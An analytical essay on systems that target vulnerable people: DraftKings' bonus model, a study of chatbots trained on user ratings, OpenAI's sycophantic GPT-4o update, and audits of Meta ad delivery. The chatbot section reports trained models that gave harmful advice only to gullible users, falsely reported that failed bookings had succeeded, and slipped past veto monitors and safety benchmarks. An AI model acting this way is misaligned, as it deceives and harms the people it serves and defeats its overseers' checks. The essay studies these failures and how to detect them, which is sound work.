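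Kalani's objection could mean two things. One is that the model predicted harm poorly. Any AUC above 0.5 is "better than guessing", which is a low bar, and the team's accuracy figures are not public. We also don't know how the team defined a customer who needed an intervention. If the definition was a customer whom the existing system later flagged, the model could at best have found the same people sooner, and would have learned to overlook anyone that system missed.

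The other possible meaning is that nobody had shown that acting on the predictions helps customers. The company's statement that it prefers approaches proven to help customers suggests that Kalani meant this. The concern is serious, because a warning may annoy a customer or send him to a competitor with weaker controls. The *Washington Examiner* article *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* quotes a researcher, Shakeri, who says that newer AI methods can detect harm before a person's spending alone reveals it, but this is an expert's claim rather than a trial result.

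Still, lack of evidence is a reason to run a trial, and DraftKings knew how to run one, having tested its bonus model, which promised more revenue, on about 5,000 casino players. It could have used the harm model to flag several thousand customers, chosen half of them at random for a phone call or a month without promotions, and compared what both halves lost over the following year. But as far as the former employees' accounts go, the harm model, which might have reduced revenue, was never presented.

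FanDuel, Fanatics and PrizePicks have decided differently and use outside firms' tools to detect risky play, CzechCrunch reports. This shows that companies can adopt such tools, but not that the tools work. A former FanDuel employee told CBS News that the company used its data to win back customers who were taking a break from gambling, so having a detection tool evidently doesn't prevent allegations about a company's marketing. FanDuel disputed the report.

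### How much of the money comes from problem gamblers

Whether a revenue model comes to favor people with gambling problems depends partly on how much of the revenue they already provide. Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, told CBS that problem gamblers are rare. Even if he is right, they could provide a large share of the revenue, because a few people can lose very large sums.

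That share is hard to measure. Researchers usually have to ask people what they spend, and gamblers don't report their losses reliably. Even a large survey of the public includes only a small number of problem gamblers who bet on sports, so a few people with very heavy losses can change the estimate a lot. Betting companies have exact figures for losses but no diagnoses. An estimate for one state and one kind of gambling also can't be applied directly to DraftKings, which earns about a third of its revenue from its online casino.

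A simple example shows how such concentration affects an uplift model. Suppose that 5% of a company's customers have a gambling problem and account for half its revenue. Each of them then loses 19 times as much as the average other customer, for instance $190 a week against $10. If a $25 bonus raises everyone's losses by 20%, those with a gambling problem each lose an extra $38 and the others an extra $2. The company therefore gains $13 on each customer with a gambling problem and loses $23 on each of the others.

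In this example, the model selects people with a gambling problem even though they are no more susceptible to bonuses than anyone else. They already lose more, so the same 20% rise in losses is a larger amount of money. The effect is stronger if they are also more susceptible, as the loss-chaser was. If the rise were only 10%, the bonus would lose money on both groups, but the small group would still rank higher.

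### What one account can show

ProPublica's *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, published a week after the *Times* article, describes what happened when a reporter imitated a problem gambler. He began cautiously, staking about $40. Over ten weeks he raised his bets to as much as $1,500, jumped from basketball to live Czech table tennis, and played 500 rounds of blackjack in one weekend. One night he lost $1,800 while chasing his losses with bigger bets. The next day, DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme.

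On another occasion, when his losses over 24 hours approached $4,500, the app sent him a message suggesting a break. He followed the suggestion and limited himself to two hours of play and $100 of deposits a day. Thirty minutes later, he received the first of four promotional alerts that day.

He deposited $21,600 in less than eight weeks without triggering a company review, according to ProPublica's *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*. DraftKings says it follows thresholds set in New Jersey, which include depositing more than $10,000 in a day or wagering more than $1 million in 90 days. Someone earning an average salary could be financially ruined without coming near either threshold. Kalani said the system had worked as intended and warned against "drawing broad conclusions" from one user's experience.

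She is right about some conclusions. One account is enough to show that a customer can behave this way without a review, but it can't show that DraftKings rewarded him for the signs of addiction. He was betting thousands of dollars, so a VIP programme based only on the amount staked would have invited him too. The account also can't show that an elasticity score influenced his promotions. The same is true of Bryan Biehl, a customer in the *Times* investigation who lost nearly $70,000 online, more than half of it with DraftKings. He received 40 promotions by email in the first two weeks of December 2024, after he had started therapy. Without knowing what other customers received, we can't tell whether the company had singled him out.

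A better experiment would use pairs of accounts that stake and lose the same amounts, one steadily and the other in bursts after losses. If the accounts that bet in bursts received more offers across many pairs, the pattern of play would be the likely cause. The reporter had lost about $12,500 after six weeks, so running 20 accounts for that long at the same rate of loss would cost about $250,000.

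ProPublica has since asked people who bet with DraftKings or FanDuel to download their betting histories with a browser extension and send them in. A large set of these histories could show how common bursts of loss-chasing are and, where they can be matched to records of offers, whether promotions tend to follow those bursts. The volunteers will not be typical customers, because people who feel badly treated have more reason to take part. Their records also won't contain DraftKings' score.

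### The inquiries and the lawsuit

Regulators can request information that reporters can't get. On 24 September, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission decided to examine how every licensed sportsbook in the state uses AI, and on 9 October it sent all seven mobile operators a questionnaire due by 3 November. According to ReadWrite's *Sportsbook AI Marketing*, the questions cover what data the systems use, how they select customers, and whether larger losses or potentially harmful behaviour can make someone more likely to receive an offer. Operators that answer no to the last question must describe the controls that prevent this. This Week in Gambling's *Massachusetts Sportsbooks Using AI Promotions?* notes that the state already forbids AI designed to make betting platforms more addictive. DraftKings says it complies with all the state's rules.

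Maine regulators were monitoring the matter in early October but had not opened a formal investigation, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). On 15 October, Louisiana's gaming board postponed the renewal of DraftKings' five-year licence and granted a conditional four-month permit, because of both the two news investigations and unfinished paperwork about shareholders. DraftKings has 30 days to explain its use of AI to the board, and a full hearing is due on 18 February. Kalani said the company had closed 175 accounts in Louisiana this year over suspected problem gambling, but she didn't know how many customers it had in the state, so the proportion couldn't be calculated.

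New York's regulators have proposed a simpler remedy, a rule against using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. The rule would apply regardless of what a score measures, but it would also ban harmless personalisation.

Customers have also sued. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports that a proposed class action reached the federal court in Massachusetts on 30 September. It accuses DraftKings of using AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and enticing them with promotions. The company denies wrongdoing. A judge has yet to decide whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of other customers. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs could ask for the model and its scores. The British litigation over Sky Betting and Gaming, which a later section covers, shows how much such records can reveal.

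### Comparing scores with later harm

It isn't public which features most affected the score, or how often high scorers had a gambling problem. Those two facts would do the most to settle the dispute. Attribution methods, which the section on asthma and pneumonia explains, could help identify the features. Knowing the features wouldn't be enough, though, because if the score rose with the number of deposits in a night, DraftKings could call that engagement while its critics called it loss-chasing.

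Establishing the second fact requires an outcome audit, which checks whom a system reaches or harms without looking inside the model. The auditor takes every customer's score from a past date, follows the customers for a year, and counts how many excluded themselves from gambling or entered treatment. The audit needs the old scores because later ones would reflect behaviour from the crisis itself.

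Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 customers exclude themselves within the year. If the score were unrelated to harm, the 10,000 customers with the highest scores would include about 100 of them. If they include 400, high scorers exclude themselves at a rate of 4%, six times the 0.67% rate for everyone else. The original test group of 5,000 might be too small to show such a difference. At the same overall rate of 1%, its 500 highest scorers would include about five people who exclude themselves even if the score were unrelated to harm, so finding ten would be only weak evidence of a link.

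Even a strong association wouldn't show whether the score found people who were already in trouble or the bonuses got them into it. Sending bonuses at random can separate the two. Suppose the company had sent bonuses to a random half of the 10,000 high scorers, and 250 of those 5,000 later excluded themselves, compared with 150 of the 5,000 who got nothing. The 3% rate in the group that got nothing would be well above everyone else's, so the score would be picking out people at risk even without a bonus. The bonuses would have caused the harm behind the 100 extra self-exclusions in the other group.

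The auditor would also compare high scorers with customers who bet just as much but have low scores. If both groups exclude themselves equally often, the score only identifies heavy gamblers. That would count against the claim that the model had learned to recognise addiction, but it would not entirely clear the company, since heavy gambling is often part of the problem.

Self-exclusion is an imperfect measure because many people with a gambling problem never exclude themselves, and some who do are only being careful. Bonuses might also keep people from excluding themselves, in which case the audit would understate the harm. Treatment records would help, but linking them to betting accounts would give someone access to very private data. The comparison with self-exclusion needs no such link, because DraftKings must know which customers are barred from playing. If it has kept the old scores,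 its analysts could probably do the first version in a few days.

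## Chat models trained on user approval

A betting company's model can only choose who receives an offer, but a chatbot also writes what the person reads. If its developers train it to win approval, it could learn both whom to treat differently and what to tell them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbots learned to give harmful advice to the few users who would approve of it and ordinary advice to everyone else. DraftKings has kept its formula private, but this team released its code and prompts, so anyone can check what the training rewarded.

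### How training on ratings works

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then to imitate good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies with no correct answer to imitate. Each reply y in conversation x receives a rating, R(x, y), and the training algorithm makes highly rated replies more likely. This pushes the model towards whatever replies give the highest average rating, E[R(x, y)].

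The ticket seller's model learned from purchases people had already made, but a chat model's replies affect the ratings it learns from. A reply that flatters or misleads the user can therefore raise the score as much as one that helps.

The scores used to train chat models have usually come from paid annotators, but companies have good reasons to use their customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. These ratings are free, track satisfaction, and can help a company tailor its chatbot to each person. The risk is that training can link a kind of person with the kind of reply that person likes, because each user's rating is attached to everything the user has told the chatbot. Annotators' ratings mostly avoid this risk because the model generally has no information about the annotator.

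A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, with no second reply for comparison. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each reply. KTO compares the model with a reference copy of itself and computes r, the logarithm of the reply's probability under the model divided by its probability under the copy. A positive r means that the model has become more likely to give that reply. Leaving out some weights, the loss is

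- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a reply labelled good
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a reply labelled bad

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the copy, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how quickly the curve rises. Reducing the loss makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, which limits how much any single reply can change the model.

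In each round, the team simulated thousands of conversations, labelled the best-rated sixteenth as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, and updated the model. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

### The simulated users

The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another copy usually played the user, with instructions that described what the user wanted and asked it to rate the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. The reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave each. If the simulated user gave a 50% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the reply scored 7.7.

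Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or overspending. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight or a restaurant table using a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error message. In the advice setting, users wondered whether to do something risky for the first time, and in the political setting, they asked leading questions that revealed their views.

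At first, the team assumed that every user would reward harmful replies. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all cases outside the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew worse. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wanted reassurance about taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on avoiding detection. In the booking setting, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, which made users more likely to take them.

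The advice result depends on a rather artificial rule, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Under this rule, users who took the risk always enjoyed it, so they tended to rate the rest of the conversation highly. The booking result needs a weaker assumption, because any user who can't see an error may thank a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

For the central experiment, the team split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users are those a chatbot can get good ratings from by harmful means. The team told Claude to describe these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist, and the others as independent and able to make their own decisions. The chatbot saw this description, presented as notes from earlier conversations, before the user's message.

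The two groups also rated replies differently. A gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, while a non-gameable user with the same problem wanted it to advise against it. The chatbot never saw these rating instructions, so it had to learn from the ratings which descriptions went with which preferences.

Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the trained model gave harmful advice to that group and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. To illustrate this, the team gave the model two almost identical descriptions of a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The model offered to explore the causes of his anger when he was described as independent, but when he was described as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

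To see why training leads to this result, suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a helpful one 3, while everyone else rates the harmful reply 2 and the helpful one 8.

| How the chatbot behaves | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 | 0% |
| Harms everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 | 100% |
| Harms only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 | 2% |

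The chatbot that targets gameable users earns the highest average satisfaction. A company that tested it on random customers would see slightly higher satisfaction than with the chatbot that helps everyone.

Average safety scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 therapy conversations from before training and 10,000 from after, and 200 in each batch are with gameable users. Before training, the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations, whether or not the user is gameable. That makes 100 conversations, about two of them with gameable users. After training, it gives a harmful reply in 40% of conversations with gameable users and in no others, which makes 80. The overall rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, so the model looks safer, but the risk to a gameable user is now 40 times as high.

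Reading a random sample of conversations may not reveal the problem either. If 1% of a general chatbot's conversations are about such personal problems and 2% of those involve gameable users, one conversation in 5,000 is at risk. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

The minority might also be much smaller than 2%. The forum post *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, since a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If a service collects 10 million rated conversations and 0.1% of them are with gameable users, the model has 10,000 examples to learn from. This is plausible, but the reported experiments don't include a service of that size.

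### How much the model needs to know about the user

Describing someone as gullible is a very strong hint, so the team ran further tests in which the signs were weaker or had no obvious meaning.

In one experiment, the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had when the descriptions mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. A developer who discovered that the chatbot gave worse advice to people with red football boots would have found the pattern without knowing that red marked gameable users.

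In another test, the notes were removed and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model had difficulty distinguishing the groups from one message, but not after a second exchange. When the openings were identical and only the later conversation could reveal the group, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

But half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which makes the task much easier. With the ratings in the table, a harmful reply has the higher expected rating only if the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. If half the users are gameable, any sign that is more common among them than among the rest raises the chance above 50%. If only 2% are, the sign must be more than 49 times as common among them. The written descriptions could be that distinctive because the researchers had created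 them to separate the groups.

Error rates of 75% and 20% would also be a problem for the chatbot if only 2% of users were gameable. For every harmful reply to a gameable user, it would give about 13 to other people, whose low ratings would discourage the behaviour. The team expected these rates to change with the share of gameable users. The experiments therefore show that a model can target a small group with clear signs, or a large group with subtle ones. It is still uncertain whether a model could target a small group with subtle signs, which is probably the usual situation in real conversations. However, real users write much more than two messages, and a chatbot with a memory can combine many weak signs, as in the browsing-history example.

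### Attempts to prevent the harm

One attempted remedy was to mix examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The team also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they kept some of the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably in all the settings.

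The vetoes failed in the therapy and political settings partly because they removed most of the obviously harmful conversations but left borderline ones for the chatbot to learn from. Suppose a neutral reply earns a rating of 5, a slightly indulgent one earns 6, and the veto allows both. Training makes the chatbot more indulgent, so the next round contains more indulgent replies. Over time, the chatbot can move towards extreme behaviour that appears in none of the approved examples. In the therapy setting, the veto model eventually rejected almost every conversation. Removing harmful examples may therefore not be enough if ratings consistently favour the more harmful of two replies that the veto allows.

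In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, which also kept them from learning about the error. The second model missed this subtler manipulation, even though its veto instructions explained that the user couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A user will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but may never find out that the chatbot's warnings about the weather in New York were a way to hide an error.

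A company could instead use the second model to block harmful replies before customers see them. That would catch most of the overt encouragement in the therapy setting but miss much of the subtle steering.

### What the safety benchmarks missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on public tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. One test measures how much the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. In another, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution after the user has said whether they like it. They also ran a toxicity test, in which the model completes each of 400 sentences 25 times.

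The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as the original model. It produced at least one toxic completion for 10% of the sentences, compared with 12% before training. Adding safety data to a therapy model's training mainly improved its test result. That model scored only 4% but still encouraged harmful behaviour.

The tests contain quiz questions and poems but no conversations with lonely users who trust the chatbot completely, so they don't trigger the learned behaviour. That behaviour spread beyond the training examples. For example, a model trained to encourage risky actions also lied about failed bookings.

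### What the model wrote as its reasons

The researchers also asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before each reply, in a section hidden from the user. They had not trained it on such reasoning.

In one example, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot claimed in its written reasoning that the drug was the only way to save his job and that validation would "keep him coming back to therapy", and it told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it listed other ways to manage his exhaustion in its reasoning and advised him against the drug.

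The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. The team calls this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. When the team tested a description in which thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. In rare cases, the reasoning openly described exploiting the user's weaknesses.

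These passages aren't a reliable record of why the model gave its advice. The instructions required the model to state a goal, then the reason for that goal, then the reason for that reason, which may have produced some of the stranger motives. Earlier research has also found that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process behind its answer. Even so, looking only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful cases. Researchers can also look for the model's representation of its user in its internal activations, which a later section covers.

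### From simulated users to real ones

The central experiment assumes that some users reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can see signs of who those users are. It shows that training can teach the chatbot to use those signs to target harmful replies. It can't show how often either assumption is true outside the simulation. The simulated users were, in effect, told to approve of harmful advice, and the user prompt described the user as hating replies that refuse to engage, which penalises a cautious chatbot.

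The researchers also found the behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't peculiar to Llama. But these models are small by today's standards, and the conversations were only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, though better training methods might change that.

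Data from real users partly support the first assumption. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked for exchanges that could disempower people in ways they would later regret. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received more thumbs-up than the baseline. The study suggests this may reflect a weakness of relying on short-term preferences, or a lasting human wish to defer to others. Either way, some real ratings reward replies that could harm the person giving them. The result doesn't show that a model trained on those ratings would learn to recognise such people.

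*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies also increased people's trust in the models. These findings make it more plausible that people reward validation, but they concern people in general, not a vulnerable minority.

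Developers have also trained chat models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model (a model that scores replies) built to predict when users would give a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predicted rates of "Love" reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates. According to the paper, this score would put too much weight on a positive tone if used alone, so the developers combined it with separate checks for safety and accuracy. A reward model that predicts approval this well would also favour any harmful reply that users love.

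### OpenAI's update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a major product is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

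The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. These are the company's early explanations of its own mistake. It didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the change in the model's behavior.

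The update passed its checks in much the same way as in the invented example above. It did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

There is no evidence, however, that the update singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI said that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The flattery was so widespread that the company noticed it within two days. If the chatbot had flattered only one user in 50, and those users had liked it, far fewer people would have complained, so a more selective failure might not be discovered as quickly.

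Ratings do not explain all sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that it arises mainly when models learn from general text and example answers, before any training on preferences. Consistent with this, the original Llama model in the simulated experiments already agreed readily with users' political opinions. But it rarely encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting until the team trained it on ratings. Earlier training may make a model generally agreeable, and training on ratings may then teach it when agreeing earns a higher rating.

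### Testing a chatbot for selective harm

A company can test a chatbot for selective harm without exposing vulnerable people to it. A reader commenting on the forum post suggested adding signs of a gameable user to the safety tests. One of the researchers guessed that this would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity, and said it should take little effort to try.

To find out whether the ratings were responsible, the company would also need a version of the model trained without them. It could give both versions the same conversations, with and without the added signs of dependence. If the signs made the advice worse only in the version trained on ratings, that would be good evidence that training on ratings caused the model to give worse advice to users who seem dependent. An outsider can compare the model's advice with and without the signs, but usually can't compare the two versions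 because only one is released.

The test also depends on the tester guessing the right signs. A tester would think to add loneliness or blind trust in the chatbot, but probably not a fondness for red. The company could avoid guessing by starting from harmful replies in its own logs and checking what the people who received them had in common.

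## Advertising on Meta's platforms: audits from outside

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, records who saw each advertisement and what they did next. Outside researchers rarely see these records, but they can buy advertisements, open accounts and ask users to share what they see. With these methods they have found that Meta often shows an advertisement to a narrower group than the advertiser asked for. So far they have mostly measured sex, race and age, which are much easier to observe than an addiction or an approaching manic episode.

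### How an advertisement reaches someone

An advertiser gives Meta a picture, some text and a budget, and says which result it wants, such as views, clicks or sales. The advertiser also chooses an audience, which can be as broad as all adults in a country or as narrow as a list of customers' phone numbers. Meta then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement.

It does this through an auction each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

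total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants. It is the same kind of prediction as the ticket seller's score. Meta also usually sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an online casino bids $40 for each new depositor and asks to reach all adults. Meta estimates that Anna has a 0.05% chance of depositing money and Beth a 0.3% chance. Ignoring ad quality, the casino's ad is worth 2 cents for Anna and 12 cents for Beth. A shoe shop's ad is worth 5 cents for either of them, so Anna sees the shoe ad and Beth sees the casino ad. If Meta's estimate for Beth is high because she has been online until four in the morning all week, the casino may have reached someone near a manic episode without asking to.

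Beth's response then becomes training data. If she clicks, Meta's estimate rises for her and for people who behave like her. Anna never sees the casino's advertisement, so Meta has little chance to discover that it underestimated her.

Ads can also reach a vulnerable group through a "lookalike" audience. A casino uploads a list of its best customers, and Meta finds other people who share their characteristics. If many of those customers have a gambling problem, the shared characteristics may include signs of it.

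Competition between advertisers can also skew the audience, even when the advertisement stays the same. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach because other advertisers bid more for them. If most advertisers avoided people in financial trouble, a low-budget advertisement might reach many of them because few others were bidding for them.

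### Do people who click on scams see more of them?

On 6 November 2025, the news agency Reuters described internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. In them, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article.

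According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system is designed to match advertisements to a user's interests. The auction formula makes this plausible, since a click should raise the estimated action rate for similar advertisements. But the article doesn't report an experiment or the size of the effect. People who click may have been seeing more scam advertisements before they clicked, perhaps because scammers targeted their age group.

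To separate the two explanations, Meta could hide clicks on scam advertisements from the personalisation system for a random half of the people who click on them. If the other half later saw more scams, the clicks would be the cause.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He did not give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

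One of Meta's measures against scams may not help the people most likely to respond to them. The company bans an advertiser only if its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it makes a likely scammer pay more to win an auction. Stone said tests of this policy had shown a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in revenue. But suppose the casino is a suspected scammer and Meta counts its bid at half its value. For one person, the casino's advertisement now counts for 4 cents instead of 8, so that person sees the shoe shop's instead. For Beth it counts for 6 cents, which is enough to win, so she still sees the casino's. Fewer people see the casino's advertisement under the penalty, but the most responsive still do.

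### Teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes another internal study, of ordinary posts rather than advertisements. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months.

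Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carries the full article, reports results for 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies. Of what they saw, 10.5% was "eating disorder adjacent", a category that included posts judging body types and posts related to disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. The 223 made up 19% of the group and, if all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, received 43% of this material. A broader set of troubling posts, including risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers.

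Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction. The posts may have made the teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts. The ranking system may also have shown more of these posts to teenagers who lingered on a few. All three explanations could be true. A difference in age or sex between the two groups could also explain some of the gap.

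Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics researcher who reviewed the study for Reuters, called the method robust and said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from searches. The ranking system therefore probably contributes, but a feed also reflects the accounts a person follows. Meta could measure the ranking system's contribution by giving a random half of such teenagers a feed that ignores how long they look at each post.

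Stone said the research showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram. But the study found that Meta's existing screening tools, designed to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that might be inappropriate for teenagers. A month before the article appeared, former Meta employee Arturo Bejar and four nonprofit groups had called Instagram's safety measures for children "woefully ineffective", according to AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025).

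### Paired advertisements

In 2019, Ali and colleagues developed a way to isolate Meta's part in choosing who sees an advertisement, using only the tools Meta offers to any advertiser. The researchers create two advertisements that differ in one respect, such as the picture. They run both at the same time with the same audience, budget and objective, so both face the same competition. Meta then reports how many people each one reached, broken down by sex, age or region. If one reaches a much higher share of men, the researchers' choice of audience can't explain the difference.

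The team spent more than $8,500 on these tests. To keep its own ads from competing, it generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers, each of which matched about 220,000 Facebook users. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% men, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% women. When the team removed the picture, text and headline, leaving only the link, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Putting the picture back restored the large difference.

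This skew could have come from users' clicks or from a prediction that Meta made in advance. To find out which, the team made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image. When the ads were targeted at all adults in the United States, the audience was 58% men for hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects and 44% men for stereotypically female ones. Users couldn't see the difference between the pictures, so Meta's software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

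The same thing happened with job advertisements. The people who saw those for lumber work were over 90% men, and the people who saw those for supermarket cashiers were 85% women, although the team had requested the same target audience for both.

Meta's reports don't include race, so the team used North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race, to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. The team could then work out the racial mix of the people reached from the number reached in each region. For the housing advertisements, it repeated the test with the regions reversed, in case people in one region wanted different homes.

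Imana and colleagues used a similar design to examine Meta's remedy. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts bids for housing advertisements so that the people who see them more closely match the people eligible to see them. It has voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. Under the settlement, the mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's eligible share and its actual share. If an audience should be half men and half women but is 40% men and 60% women, the mismatch is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

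The team ran the same advertisement with and without the adjustment. The adjustment reduced the mismatch, but the advertisement reached fewer unique people per dollar spent. This lower reach is a drawback for housing advertisements. It might be a benefit for casino advertisements, but the system doesn't cover gambling.

This remedy would also be hard to extend to vulnerable states, because Meta has to know roughly who belongs to each group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. A similar estimate of who has a gambling problem would be dangerous for an advertising company to hold. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses the milder problem of reducing the skew when demographic data are missing.

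### Test accounts and donated data

Test accounts let researchers vary the person who receives advertisements, whereas paired advertisements vary what Meta has to deliver. Researchers can open accounts with the same stated age, sex and location, then randomly assign half to click on scam advertisements and half to click on the same number of ordinary ones. If the first half then see more scams, clicking on scams caused the difference. Outsiders could use this experiment to test the claim in Meta's documents. ProPublica's test of DraftKings used a single account, so it had no such comparison.

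According to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, when users signalled that they wanted to be thin, Instagram suggested accounts that posted upsetting pictures of dangerously thin women, and many of those accounts openly encouraged anorexia or bulimia. The recommendations responded to an interest the users had shown, which is easier for a ranking system to detect than an illness a user has never mentioned. Test accounts also lack a real user's years of history, and the researchers have to guess how a vulnerable person would behave.

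Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, paid Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements in their feeds for three months. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 contributed enough data. The team labelled 32,587 advertisements by hand and surveyed participants about which ones they disliked. It classed four types as problematic: deceptive advertisements, clickbait, apparent violations of Facebook's rules, and advertisements on sensitive subjects such as loans, weight loss and gambling.

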